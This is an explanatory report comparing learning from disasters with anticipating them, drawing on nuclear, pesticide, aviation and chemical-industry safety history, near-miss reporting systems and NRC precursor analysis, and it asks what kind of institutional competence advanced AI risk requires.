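# Learning from disasters or acting before them: which kind of institutional competence AI risk demands

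## Two kinds of competence, and the conditions for trial and error

Governments and companies that handle dangerous technologies can make them safer in two ways. They can wait until something goes wrong, find out why, and change the rules, or they can work out beforehand what might go wrong and guard against it. Most safety institutions do some of each, but the skills differ enough that an institution can be excellent at one and poor at the other. Since the 1970s, engineers and political scientists have argued over how far a society should rely on each, at first mainly about nuclear power and toxic chemicals. The same argument is now part of the debate on how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

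Reactive competence is an institution's ability to find out why a visible failure happened and change rules and practice so that it rarely recurs. Anticipatory competence is the ability to identify a hazard and reduce it adequately before it causes harm.

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, describes two decisions from the 1970s that show the difference between reacting to harm and anticipating it. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide called leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe nervous disorders, the press took up the story, and the agency quickly withdrew its approval. Evidence available before the approval had already suggested a link to nervous disorders, but the case still counts as reactive because the agency did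 not act on it until people fell ill. Also in 1974, two scientists reported that the fluorocarbon gases in aerosol sprays might thin the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and so cause millions of skin cancers. The United States anticipated this harm by banning most of these sprays on the basis of the theory, with no direct evidence that they had hurt anyone.

### Where the distinction comes from

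Correcting errors as they appear is the normal way to run public affairs. Most social scientists who study decisions hold that nobody can foresee enough to get a complex policy right at the first attempt, so people have to make errors and correct them. Engineers have traditionally worked in much the same way. Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, gave one of the clearest early statements that some technologies rule this out, arguing that engineers cannot learn reactor safety by trial and error. Häfele, a German physicist who had helped design reactors, was trying to make sense of the public opposition to nuclear power, much of which he thought wrong.

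Häfele starts from the fact that any safety device can fail. Engineers can add backups until the probability of failure is as small as they like, but they cannot make it zero, because predicting what a machine will do requires knowing its starting conditions as well as the laws of physics. Even to predict how a particular apple will fall, someone must know Newton's law and also measure the apple's position and motion at a given moment. Nobody can measure such conditions completely for a whole power plant. Engineers usually deal with these unknowns by building a machine, watching it fail and building a better one. With a large reactor, the failure could be too big for this method. Häfele wrote that every country is too small for such experiments, and that eventually even the globe is too small.

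Engineers can instead test the parts, such as the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods. But to predict how the whole plant will behave, they need a prior idea of how the parts will interact, and joining the parts introduces details that no test of a single part covered. So they test larger and larger units. Häfele noticed that the closer a test comes to the real plant, the less it teaches about any other case, until a test of an entire plant shows only that one device worked in one place at one time.

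Experience can therefore never settle all of the risk. Häfele called what remains the residual risk and coined the word "hypotheticality" for the condition of having to reason about it. Theory and experiment normally correct each other, but below the level of the residual risk the experiment never takes place, so the debate has to stay inconclusive, however able the participants are.

His most concrete example concerns routine radiation rather than accidents. Two critics of nuclear power, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, took the cancer rate observed after large doses, which Häfele put at about 120 cases per million people for each rem (a unit of radiation dose), and assumed that the same rate per rem holds for tiny doses. At the legal limit of the time, 0.17 rem a year, this gives 0.17 × 120 × 200, or about 4,000 extra cancers among 200 million Americans. After a public dispute, the regulators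 moved to a limit of 0.005 rem, which gives 120 extra cancers by the same calculation. But the evidence came from doses of about 50 rem or more, ten thousand times the new limit. The United States also had some 300,000 cancers a year, and chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about 550. If the 120 extra cases existed, nobody could detect them, so observation could not settle the dispute.

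Häfele believed that the formal argument required by American reactor licensing could take the place of trial and error. Designers had to answer their opponents before a responsible body, under deadlines and over several rounds. This probably did discipline them. Häfele wrote that designers, himself included, had first tried thinking hard and consulting privately, but that only the formal confrontation allowed the analysis a design needs. It is still a weaker substitute for experience than he claimed, because the parties to a hearing can come to share the same mistake, and events may never correct it. He saw the same problem in nuclear war, which nobody could learn to wage by trial and error, and expected it to arise with large-scale interference with the climate.

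The distinction developed differently in American political science. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) observed that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, but that a society that comes to fear catastrophe from the slightest error will want to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. They saw a problem with this, because the evils that might appear are unlimited in number, unlike those that do.

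The following spring a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days Wildavsky (1979) attacked the lesson he expected people to draw, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal *American Scientist*. Trial and error means acting, observing the errors, and correcting them. Wildavsky used "trial without error" as a criticism of the rule that would replace it, under which a society allows a new thing only once somebody has shown that it will do no harm. He argued that there is no learning without error, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

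In the same letter Wildavsky described a conflict between anticipation and resilience, which later became the subject of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). Its chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind, which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn to bounce back. Forbidding the sale of a drug is anticipatory, while a drug industry that can invent new medicines for new diseases is a source of resilience. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book by Short (1990), links the two pairs of terms: fast, decentralised trial and error supports resilience, while anticipation depends on slow, central regulation of trials.

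Wildavsky and Wildavsky say in *Risk and Safety* that to anticipate well, people must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. To be resilient, they need much less foresight but a much larger stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and organisation, that they can use on unexpected problems. Wildavsky thought the requirements for anticipation were so often impossible to meet that he preferred resilience nearly everywhere, except where people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it.

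The idea was not new by then. A review from the Cato Institute called the distinction commonplace among risk managers, who used other words for it. Wildavsky's terms also do not match the two competences exactly. Resilience is broader than reactive competence because it includes coping with harm as well as learning from it. Anticipation in his sense is narrower than anticipatory competence. He had a central authority in mind, but a manufacturer can also find a hazard before it causes harm, by testing its own product before selling it.

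### When trial and error works

Häfele gave up on trial and error because the possible disaster was so large. Morone and Woodhouse also considered time. They argue that for trial and error to work well, the effects of errors must be bearably mild and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly after the trial begins. They use "feedback" to mean the process by which errors become apparent.

The leptophos workers suffered badly, but the error was still "bearably mild" in the sense that the country around them could investigate and correct it. It matters as much that feedback is "intelligible" as that it comes "promptly". If a police force adds patrols and crime falls, the cause may be the patrols, the economy or the weather, and a force that credits the patrols may carry the wrong lesson to the next city. Delayed feedback lets harm build up while nobody knows of it. Persuasive evidence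 against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had recommended that officials proceed by small steps and corrections, and *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* similarly argues that sparse, late or uncertain feedback undermines the learning on which his method depends.

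Both conditions vary by degree, and Morone and Woodhouse made them the two axes of a matrix. They put ordinary business such as budgeting in the corner where errors are mild and feedback is prompt. The technologies below come from their case histories.

| | Errors bearably mild | Errors possibly catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback prompt** | Early insecticides, which killed bees | Nuclear power reactors |
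| **Feedback delayed** | Arsenic sprays, which built up in soil | Fluorocarbons, which threaten the ozone layer |

The case of the bees shows trial and error at its best. Beekeepers noticed losses soon after farmers began to use the new insecticides in the 1870s. Orchard owners needed the bees for pollination, so they had good reason to listen. Entomologists enclosed a tree and some bees in a net, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom had gone, and orchard owners quickly complied.

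Arsenic in the soil followed a different course, although it came from the same kind of product. Some farmers suspected damage almost immediately, in the 1860s, and a few early tests supported them, but more reassuring tests got more publicity. Sprayed fields also yielded more, and for half a century this prompt benefit obscured the slower damage. By the 1920s the soil of some orchards held as much as 600 parts per million of arsenic, over forty times the natural level, and farmers there struggled to keep young trees alive. The two cases also show that the matrix sorts errors more than technologies, since one product can lead to errors in several of its cells.

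People would probably know about a serious reactor accident within hours. Fast feedback is little help if the first such accident is unbearable, so nuclear regulators never relied on ordinary trial and error, even in the earliest days. Fluorocarbons offer neither prompt feedback nor bearable errors. Industry released them for years before anyone suspected a problem, and scientists raised the alarm from theory and computer models, without any visible injury to warn them. Feedback on nuclear waste could be even slower, since some consequences of burying it badly might not appear for hundreds or thousands of years.

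Morone and Woodhouse had expected long delays and severe consequences to make trial and error useless for toxic chemicals, but they found that it had worked better than that for pesticides. Delayed feedback slowed learning without stopping it, and by the 1980s most Americans appeared to be safer from pesticides than a generation earlier. This is evidence against any simple rule that slow feedback rules out trial and error. It is weaker evidence where errors are severe, because the harm from pesticides stayed bearable long enough for people to learn from it. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this partly to an ecosystem that was more resilient than anyone had reason to expect.

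### Making errors safe to make

An institution can have both kinds of competence. Wildavsky, for all his polemics, wrote in the 1979 letter that the choice is a matter of balance. He would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and left the rest to resilience. American law has long used both approaches. Injured people can sue for damages afterwards, and regulation sets penalties beforehand to stop harmful practices. The line between the two can shift, though, and Short reports Wildavsky's complaint that the courts had made injury law more like regulation by holding defendants liable without proof of negligence. Lodge (2009) notes that with natural disasters, a government must decide both how much defence to build and how to deal with the aftermath.

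Morone and Woodhouse argue that when a problem does not suit trial and error, decision makers should change the problem until it does. If errors could be severe, they should limit the potential damage first and then proceed by trial and error. If nobody can tell what caused what, they should run a pilot programme under controlled conditions. If feedback takes too long, they should try several things at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders did not have time to try one method of enriching uranium, wait for the result and then try another, so they pursued several together and adjusted as results came in. Pilots and air traffic controllers learn from mistakes in simulators because they may not survive, or be forgiven, a mistake in a real emergency.

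Foresight of this kind creates conditions in which people can learn from error. The clearest case in the book is research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s the National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others, in case a dangerous organism escaped. Researchers could then run experiments under containment, including deliberate tests of the worst cases critics had feared. As the results proved reassuring, the agency gradually relaxed the rules. Morone and Woodhouse drew on such cases to build a general system of five strategies, the first of which is initial protection.

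Nuclear reactors show a limit of trial and error. Early American regulators relied on a containment building to hold whatever an accident might release, which would have kept even a serious error bearable. Reactors then grew, and for those built after 1966 regulators no longer assumed that containment would hold. They had to focus on preventing the accident, without the experience of a full accident to tell them whether they had succeeded. Melting a reactor on purpose would not have taught them much because, as Morone and Woodhouse point out, a meltdown can follow many courses and one test would try only a few. Häfele makes a similar point about testing whole plants. Smaller experiments did narrow particular uncertainties, and regulators repeatedly changed their rules after minor incidents, so reactor safety owed more to trial and error than Häfele's argument would suggest. But regulators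 could not learn about the worst accident this way. For the ozone layer, there was no barrier to build and little that anyone could test, so protecting it depended almost entirely on theory and monitoring.

Will serious errors involving advanced AI be mild enough, and be noticed soon enough, for institutions to learn from them and correct course? Or could the first such error leave nobody able to learn from it, so that institutions must find and reduce the danger before it does any harm?

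## How aviation and industrial safety learned from disasters

Airlines and their regulators are the usual example of reactive competence. Chemical and oil companies have also learned from disasters, but more slowly and less evenly. In both industries, turning a disaster into safer practice takes six steps, and learning stops if any one of them fails.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| People notice the failure | Sudden, visible harm, or someone who counts the cases |
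| Evidence survives | Recorders, wreckage, documents and witnesses that nobody destroys or withholds |
| Investigators establish the cause | Expertise, money, time, and independence from anyone who may be at fault |
| A regulator changes a rule, or a manufacturer a design | Legal authority, a remedy that works, and a cost that people will accept |
| The change reaches every operator | Knowledge of who runs the same equipment, instructions for changing it, and deadlines |
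| Someone enforces it | Inspections, penalties, and people who remember what the rule is for |

### From the wreck of TWA 800 to a binding rule

On 17 July 1996, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded twelve minutes after take-off and fell into the Atlantic off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but has no power to make rules, set out to find the cause.

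The wreckage was scattered across an area of sea floor about four miles long and three and a half miles wide. Navy divers recovered both flight recorders within a week. The cockpit tape ended with a very loud sound lasting a fraction of a second, which investigators compared with tapes from earlier disasters. The sound rose and died away almost instantly on the tapes from two 747s destroyed by bombs. It rose more slowly on the tapes from a 747 that had lost a cargo door in flight and a Philippine Airlines 737 whose fuel tank had exploded at Manila in 1990. The TWA tape resembled those two tapes much more than the ones from the bombings.

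Salvage crews spent months raising the wreckage and, according to the NTSB, recovered more than 95% of the airplane. Investigators rebuilt a 93-foot section, including the center fuel tank. They examined every piece and found no physical evidence of a bomb or a missile. Other crashes leave much less evidence. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board, and searches over the next decade found neither its recorders nor the main wreckage. Investigators could not establish the cause, so the main changes that followed were to how airplanes are tracked.

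The NTSB concluded its investigation of TWA 800, the most expensive in its history, in August 2000. Its report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean*, gives the probable cause as an explosion of fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre wing tank. Equipment beneath the tank had warmed the vapour. Investigators never learned for certain what ignited it, but they thought a short circuit outside the tank had most likely sent excess voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. They also found a mistaken assumption in the design that mattered whatever the source of ignition. Engineers and regulators had believed that they could prevent tank explosions solely by keeping out every ignition source, so the 747 had nothing to stop the vapour from becoming flammable.

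The board had already recommended in December 1996, five months after the crash, that airplanes stop flying with explosive vapour in their fuel tanks, and had suggested systems that would fill the empty space with nitrogen. But only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could require this, and it first tried to improve the old approach of keeping ignition sources out of the tanks. Its *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review* (2001) required manufacturers to show that their designs achieved this.

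New ignition sources still kept appearing. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists several that the manufacturers' reviews had missed. In one type of Airbus, a badly fitted screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump and cause a spark. A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, close to brakes that often get hot enough to ignite fuel vapour. Mechanics had fitted Teflon sleeves around the pump wires of some older Boeings to prevent sparks, but the sleeves wore out early, and in 2006 a tank exploded at Bangalore on an airplane that had them. The FAA concluded that it would probably never find every source. By then, years of research had also made nitrogen systems far cheaper than expected. The agency proposed a rule in November 2005 and published the final one on 21 July 2008,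 twelve years after the crash. It required manufacturers and airlines either to make the vapour less flammable or to stop an ignition from becoming an explosion.

Cost explains some of the delay. The FAA projected that, without further action, tank explosions would destroy four more American airplanes in 35 years, and it expected the new rule to prevent one or two of these losses. It estimated that losing one large, full airplane would cost $1.2 billion or more, but about 2,700 existing airplanes and 2,300 new ones would need the equipment. The board, which did not have to weigh costs in this way, kept pressing for its recommendation, which it had put on its list of most wanted safety improvements in 2002, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*.

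The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required airplanes of the main models to have the equipment if they were built after 27 December 2010. Passenger airlines had to fit it to half of their affected fleets by 26 December 2014 and to the rest by 26 December 2017, more than 21 years after the crash. They could have one more year if they cooled parked airplanes from the ground in warm weather, which keeps the tanks cooler.

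Airlines could not fit the equipment without instructions from Boeing. Chew (2015), in *Boeing Was Just Hit With a $12 Million Fine*, reports that Boeing delivered these 301 days late for the 747 and 406 days late for the 757, which affected 383 American airplanes. The FAA proposed a penalty of $13.57 million in 2012. Boeing agreed to pay $12 million three years later, but this sum also settled a case about badly shaped fasteners and eleven other matters, according to AP's *FAA fines Boeing $12M for fuel tank, other violations*. The fine was small for a company of Boeing's size, and the threat of a further $24 million if it broke the agreement probably mattered as much.

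Smaller corrections came sooner, and by August 2012 the FAA had issued 283 directives on preventing ignition in and around fuel tanks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Proposed Penalty for Boeing* (2012). Even so, the effort that followed TWA 800 started late. The FAA counted 18 airplanes that tank explosions had damaged or destroyed since 1960. The Manila explosion, six years before TWA 800, also happened in warm weather with a nearly empty centre tank, but it happened on the ground and killed eight people. The basic design assumption changed only after the much larger disaster of TWA 800. While the FAA was working on the remedy, another 737 exploded at Bangkok in 2001 and killed one person.

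### Why investigators do not assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for investigating air accidents. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law follows the same principle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation* describes the National Transportation Safety Board's inquiries as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. The U.S. Code bars anyone suing for damages from using any part of a board report on the accident as evidence. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can bring charges, but they have to build their own case.

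The people who know most about an accident are often those who may have caused it, such as the mechanic who closed the panel or the engineers who designed the pump. If their answers could ruin them, they would have good reason to say little. Investigators also rely on manufacturers for drawings, test data and staff.

Blame can also end an inquiry too early. A court's job is done once it finds a pilot negligent, but an investigator still has to ask why a trained pilot made the mistake and whether other pilots will make it too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, for which the pilots took most of the blame. It cites researcher Madeleine Elish's view that the main causes lay in how the crew and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. Since the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification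 recognised, only the pilots were left to blame. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb responsibility for a failure of the whole system.

Investigators also need independence from the regulator. In the TWA case, the board faulted a principle on which the FAA had certified airplanes for decades. An agency investigating its own decisions would have found it harder to reach that conclusion, and perhaps to publish it.

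This separation is weakest when people suspect a crime. The FBI ran its own investigation of TWA 800 for sixteen months, in case someone had shot down or bombed the airplane. Conflicts in other countries have been worse, and ICAO reported in March 2026 that some governments had halted safety investigations or handed them entirely to other organisations, so that the final report came late or never appeared. The country where an airplane crashes normally investigates, even if it has an interest in the answer. New ICAO standards, which apply only from November 2028, are meant to protect such investigations. Under the accompanying guidance, a government in this position may hand the inquiry to another country or invite outside observers.

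### How much of the safety record comes from accidents

Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures risk as a passenger's chance of dying on any one flight. MIT News' *Study* gives his worldwide figures, which include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The last column compares each period with the one before.

| Period | Passenger deaths | Improvement |
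|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Passengers in the latest period were about 39 times safer than those of the late 1960s and 1970s. The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. When Barnett published the figure for 2008 to 2017, MIT News noted that the risk had been falling faster, by nearly a factor of three per decade.

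Barnett's latest paper mainly measures the fall and does not divide it among causes. He suggests that it came from new technology such as collision-avoidance systems, from extensive training, and from the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give part of the credit to risk modelling, in which engineers map the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely each one is. Engineers can do this before any accident, so some of aviation's record is due to anticipatory competence.

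These causes are hard to separate because accidents prompted much of the technology. Research on collision avoidance became more urgent after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress required the equipment after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. But airlines bought better engines mainly because they were more powerful and cheaper to run, though they were also more reliable, and satellite navigation began as a military project. Flight simulators improved with computers, but crashes helped determine which emergencies pilots practise in them.

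The FAA expected the fuel tank rule to prevent only one or two accidents in 35 years, even though the rule followed the most thorough investigation in the board's history. This suggests that a single lesson adds little to safety. A 39-fold improvement would require many such lessons or other sources of safety, and probably both.

Flying kept getting safer even as fatal accidents became rare, which also suggests that airlines did not learn only from crashes. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by safety record, and the two safer groups had only seven fatal accidents from 2018 to 2022. If airlines had learned mainly from such accidents, progress should have slowed. Old lessons may explain part of the continued improvement, since each new airplane that replaces an old one includes decades of corrections. But airlines also had other material to learn from, including confidential reports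 of errors that hurt nobody.

Passengers in the third group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group, where the risk was about 1 in 80 million. Their risk was roughly 1 in 2.2 million, slightly worse than the world average for 1998 to 2007. Airlines in these countries can read the same accident reports as everyone else, but many probably lack the money, trained staff and strict inspectors to act on them. Learning from accidents therefore accounts for a substantial part of aviation's safety record, though nobody can quantify the share, and it worked only where institutions could carry out all six steps.

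### Chemical plants and oil platforms

Accidents at industrial plants are harder to learn from than airplane accidents. Few plants are identical, they have no flight recorders, and for most of the twentieth century no permanent independent body investigated their accidents. Instead, governments usually set up an inquiry after each disaster and then passed a law.

In 1974, a chemical company at Flixborough in England removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Nobody calculated the forces on the pipe, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer, whose holder might have objected, was vacant. About two months later, on 1 June, the pipe gave way. A cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used to make nylon, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Chemical engineers learned to treat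 every modification, even a temporary one, as a new design that someone competent must check.

Two years later a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, many of them children, developed a severe skin disease. Officials evacuated more than 700 people, but began only about two weeks after the release, partly because they did not know at first what the cloud contained. The two accidents led to a 1982 European directive, usually called the Seveso Directive. It required companies holding large amounts of dangerous substances to identify their hazards, prepare safety reports and emergency plans, and make sure people nearby knew what to do. Governments had to report major accidents to the European Commission, which kept a register so that companies in one country could learn from failures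 in another.

The worst industrial accident in history happened in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984, when a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide released methyl isocyanate gas over the city. The gas killed more than 2,000 people almost immediately, and estimates of the final toll run to 15,000 or more. The United States changed its own laws in response, especially after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital in 1985. A 1986 law required communities to plan for emergencies and gave them the right to know which chemicals local plants held. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments ordered regulators to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. They also created a Chemical Safety Board modelled on the NTSB, though it did not begin work until 1998.

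Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Bhopal, which people commonly mistake for freak accidents, involve well-known hazards that organisations failed to act on. Bhopal supports their argument, because a Union Carbide team had listed serious hazards at the plant in 1982. In such cases investigators learn little that is technically new, but the disaster makes it politically possible to require what some engineers already wanted.

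In Britain, a disaster led to an unusually far-reaching reform that required offshore operators to anticipate major accidents. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. From 1992, each installation needed a safety case, in which the operator had to identify the major hazards and convince the regulator that it had controlled them. Häfele had praised the same kind of formal argument in reactor licensing.

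Industrial safety has no measure of success as clear as aviation's deaths per boarding. Plants differ too much and disasters are too rare for anyone to say confidently how many deaths each of these laws has prevented.

### Where the process breaks

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when correction comes too slowly. On 29 October 2018, a new 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

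The first steps of the process worked well. Divers found the flight data recorder within three days, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond. In December the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. Boeing was already working on new software, and the FAA let the airplanes keep flying in the meantime because it expected pilots who knew of the problem to cope.

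Fifteen crashes over roughly 45 years averages one every three years, with a lower rate at first, while the fleet was small. By that estimate, waiting some months for the software must have looked tolerable. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The crew had tried the procedure in the directive and still lost control. China grounded the airplane the next day, and the FAA followed two days later and kept it grounded until late 2020.

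The second 737 MAX crash happened even though investigators knew enough after the first to suspect the software. The regulator had chosen a weak interim remedy and overestimated how well pilots would carry it out. Kroll and colleagues trace the original flaw to business pressure. They write that Boeing pointed to the system's successful record on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Despite aviation's long record of learning from disasters, a manufacturer still gave its regulator false reassurance about a new part.

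Institutions can also forget lessons long after learning them. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz spent much of his career arguing that organisations have no memory, because the people who remember an accident retire or move, and their successors see only a costly rule with no obvious purpose. BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with the oil company Amoco at the end of 1998. One of the refinery's units could release flammable liquid through an old type of open stack. Amoco's standards called for phasing such stacks out, but it had rebuilt this one in 1997, and BP left it in use. In March 2005 liquid poured out of the stack and ignited, killing 15 workers. The Chemical Safety Board found that mergers, changes of leadership and budget cuts had all contributed.

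The American space agency NASA made a similar mistake twice, with no change of owner in between. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had warned against launching in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had come to accept damage to the rocket seals as normal because earlier flights had survived it, which she called the normalization of deviance. NASA reformed its safety organisation after the inquiry. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Managers had become used to foam damage in much the same way.

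### What made this learning possible

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year with very similar airplanes. A flaw that would appear once in many years on a single airplane will therefore appear somewhere in the world fleet, and correcting it can protect thousands of other airplanes. Chemical companies had fewer similar plants and so learned less from each accident.

The losses were also bounded. The deadliest accident in aviation, a collision of two 747s on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Bhopal killed many times more and devastated a city, but India and the United States could still investigate the disaster, pass laws and compensate victims.

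Investigators could usually find the cause of an accident because engineers had designed every part and kept the drawings. This may be harder with advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit an AI model to data by an automatic process rather than designing it part by part, so they have no complete blueprint of how it works inside. An investigator might have a perfect record of what the system did and still be unable to explain why. Kroll and colleagues would object that accidents arise from whole organisations as well as from components, and that investigators can examine incentives, deadlines and ignored warnings at an AI company as they did at NASA. That is true, and such an investigation would help correct much that is wrong with the company, but it would help less if the fault lay in the model and might recur in the next version.

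Finally, the technology changed more slowly than the rules. The 747 that exploded in 1996 had been in service for 25 years. Airlines were still flying 737s, 747s, 767s and A320s when the last deadline for the fuel tank equipment arrived in 2017, so a remedy that took two decades could still protect the airplanes it was designed for.

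## Learning from near misses instead of disasters

Airlines and their regulators also learn from events that kill nobody. A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. A precursor is an event or condition on a known path to disaster, such as a broken backup generator at a nuclear plant. Both are far more common than disasters, so an institution that can learn from them gets more evidence sooner and with much less harm. It is still learning from experience, but it corrects the hazard before the worst harm occurs.

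### Confidential reports and flight data

In December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, according to NASA (2021). The United pilots told their company, which warned its other crews, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

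The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union objected that the agency that punishes pilots should not also receive their reports, and suggested NASA instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA funding.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lets anyone send reports, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. If a report concerns a broken rule, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence as long as four conditions hold: the violation was not deliberate; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and the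 person sent the report within ten days. To protect the reporter's identity, NASA returns the part of the form that carries their name, which serves as proof that they reported, and later destroys the original.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and can send an alert, with names removed, to whoever can fix the problem. They group reports about the same event, telephone the reporter if something is unclear, and code selected reports for a public database. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Its staff cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but recipients often do. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA began correcting a chart that differed from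 the one its controllers used.

Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often errors happen. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The increase probably has more to do with people's willingness to report than with the danger of flying. Pilots also cannot report mistakes they never noticed.

Airlines partly fill this gap with flight-data monitoring. They use software to check the recorded data from routine flights and flag those that exceeded set limits, for example by approaching a runway too fast or landing too hard. If many crews exceed a limit at the same airport, the approach procedure may be at fault. ICAO requires such programmes for operators of large airplanes. In the United States they are voluntary, and the FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish anyone, except for criminal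 or deliberate acts. But engineers have to choose the limits beforehand, so the software finds only the kinds of trouble they thought to look for.

### Calculating how close a reactor came

The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and estimates how likely each event was to end in disaster. Its method comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which modelled the risk of reactor cores melting. In 1978 a review group recommended analysing real events in the same way.

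A near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio showed why institutions need to learn from such events. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor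 Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plants must report certain failures to the NRC, and a first screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant that includes the known paths to core damage and the probability that each pump, valve or human action along them will fail. The analyst changes the model to match the event, for example by setting a broken pump's probability of failure to 1, and recalculates the probability of core damage.

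If the event itself started an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that emergency. If equipment was defective but no emergency occurred, the result is the increase in risk while the defect lasted:

increase = P(core damage with the defect) − P(core damage without it)

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, an "important" precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress.

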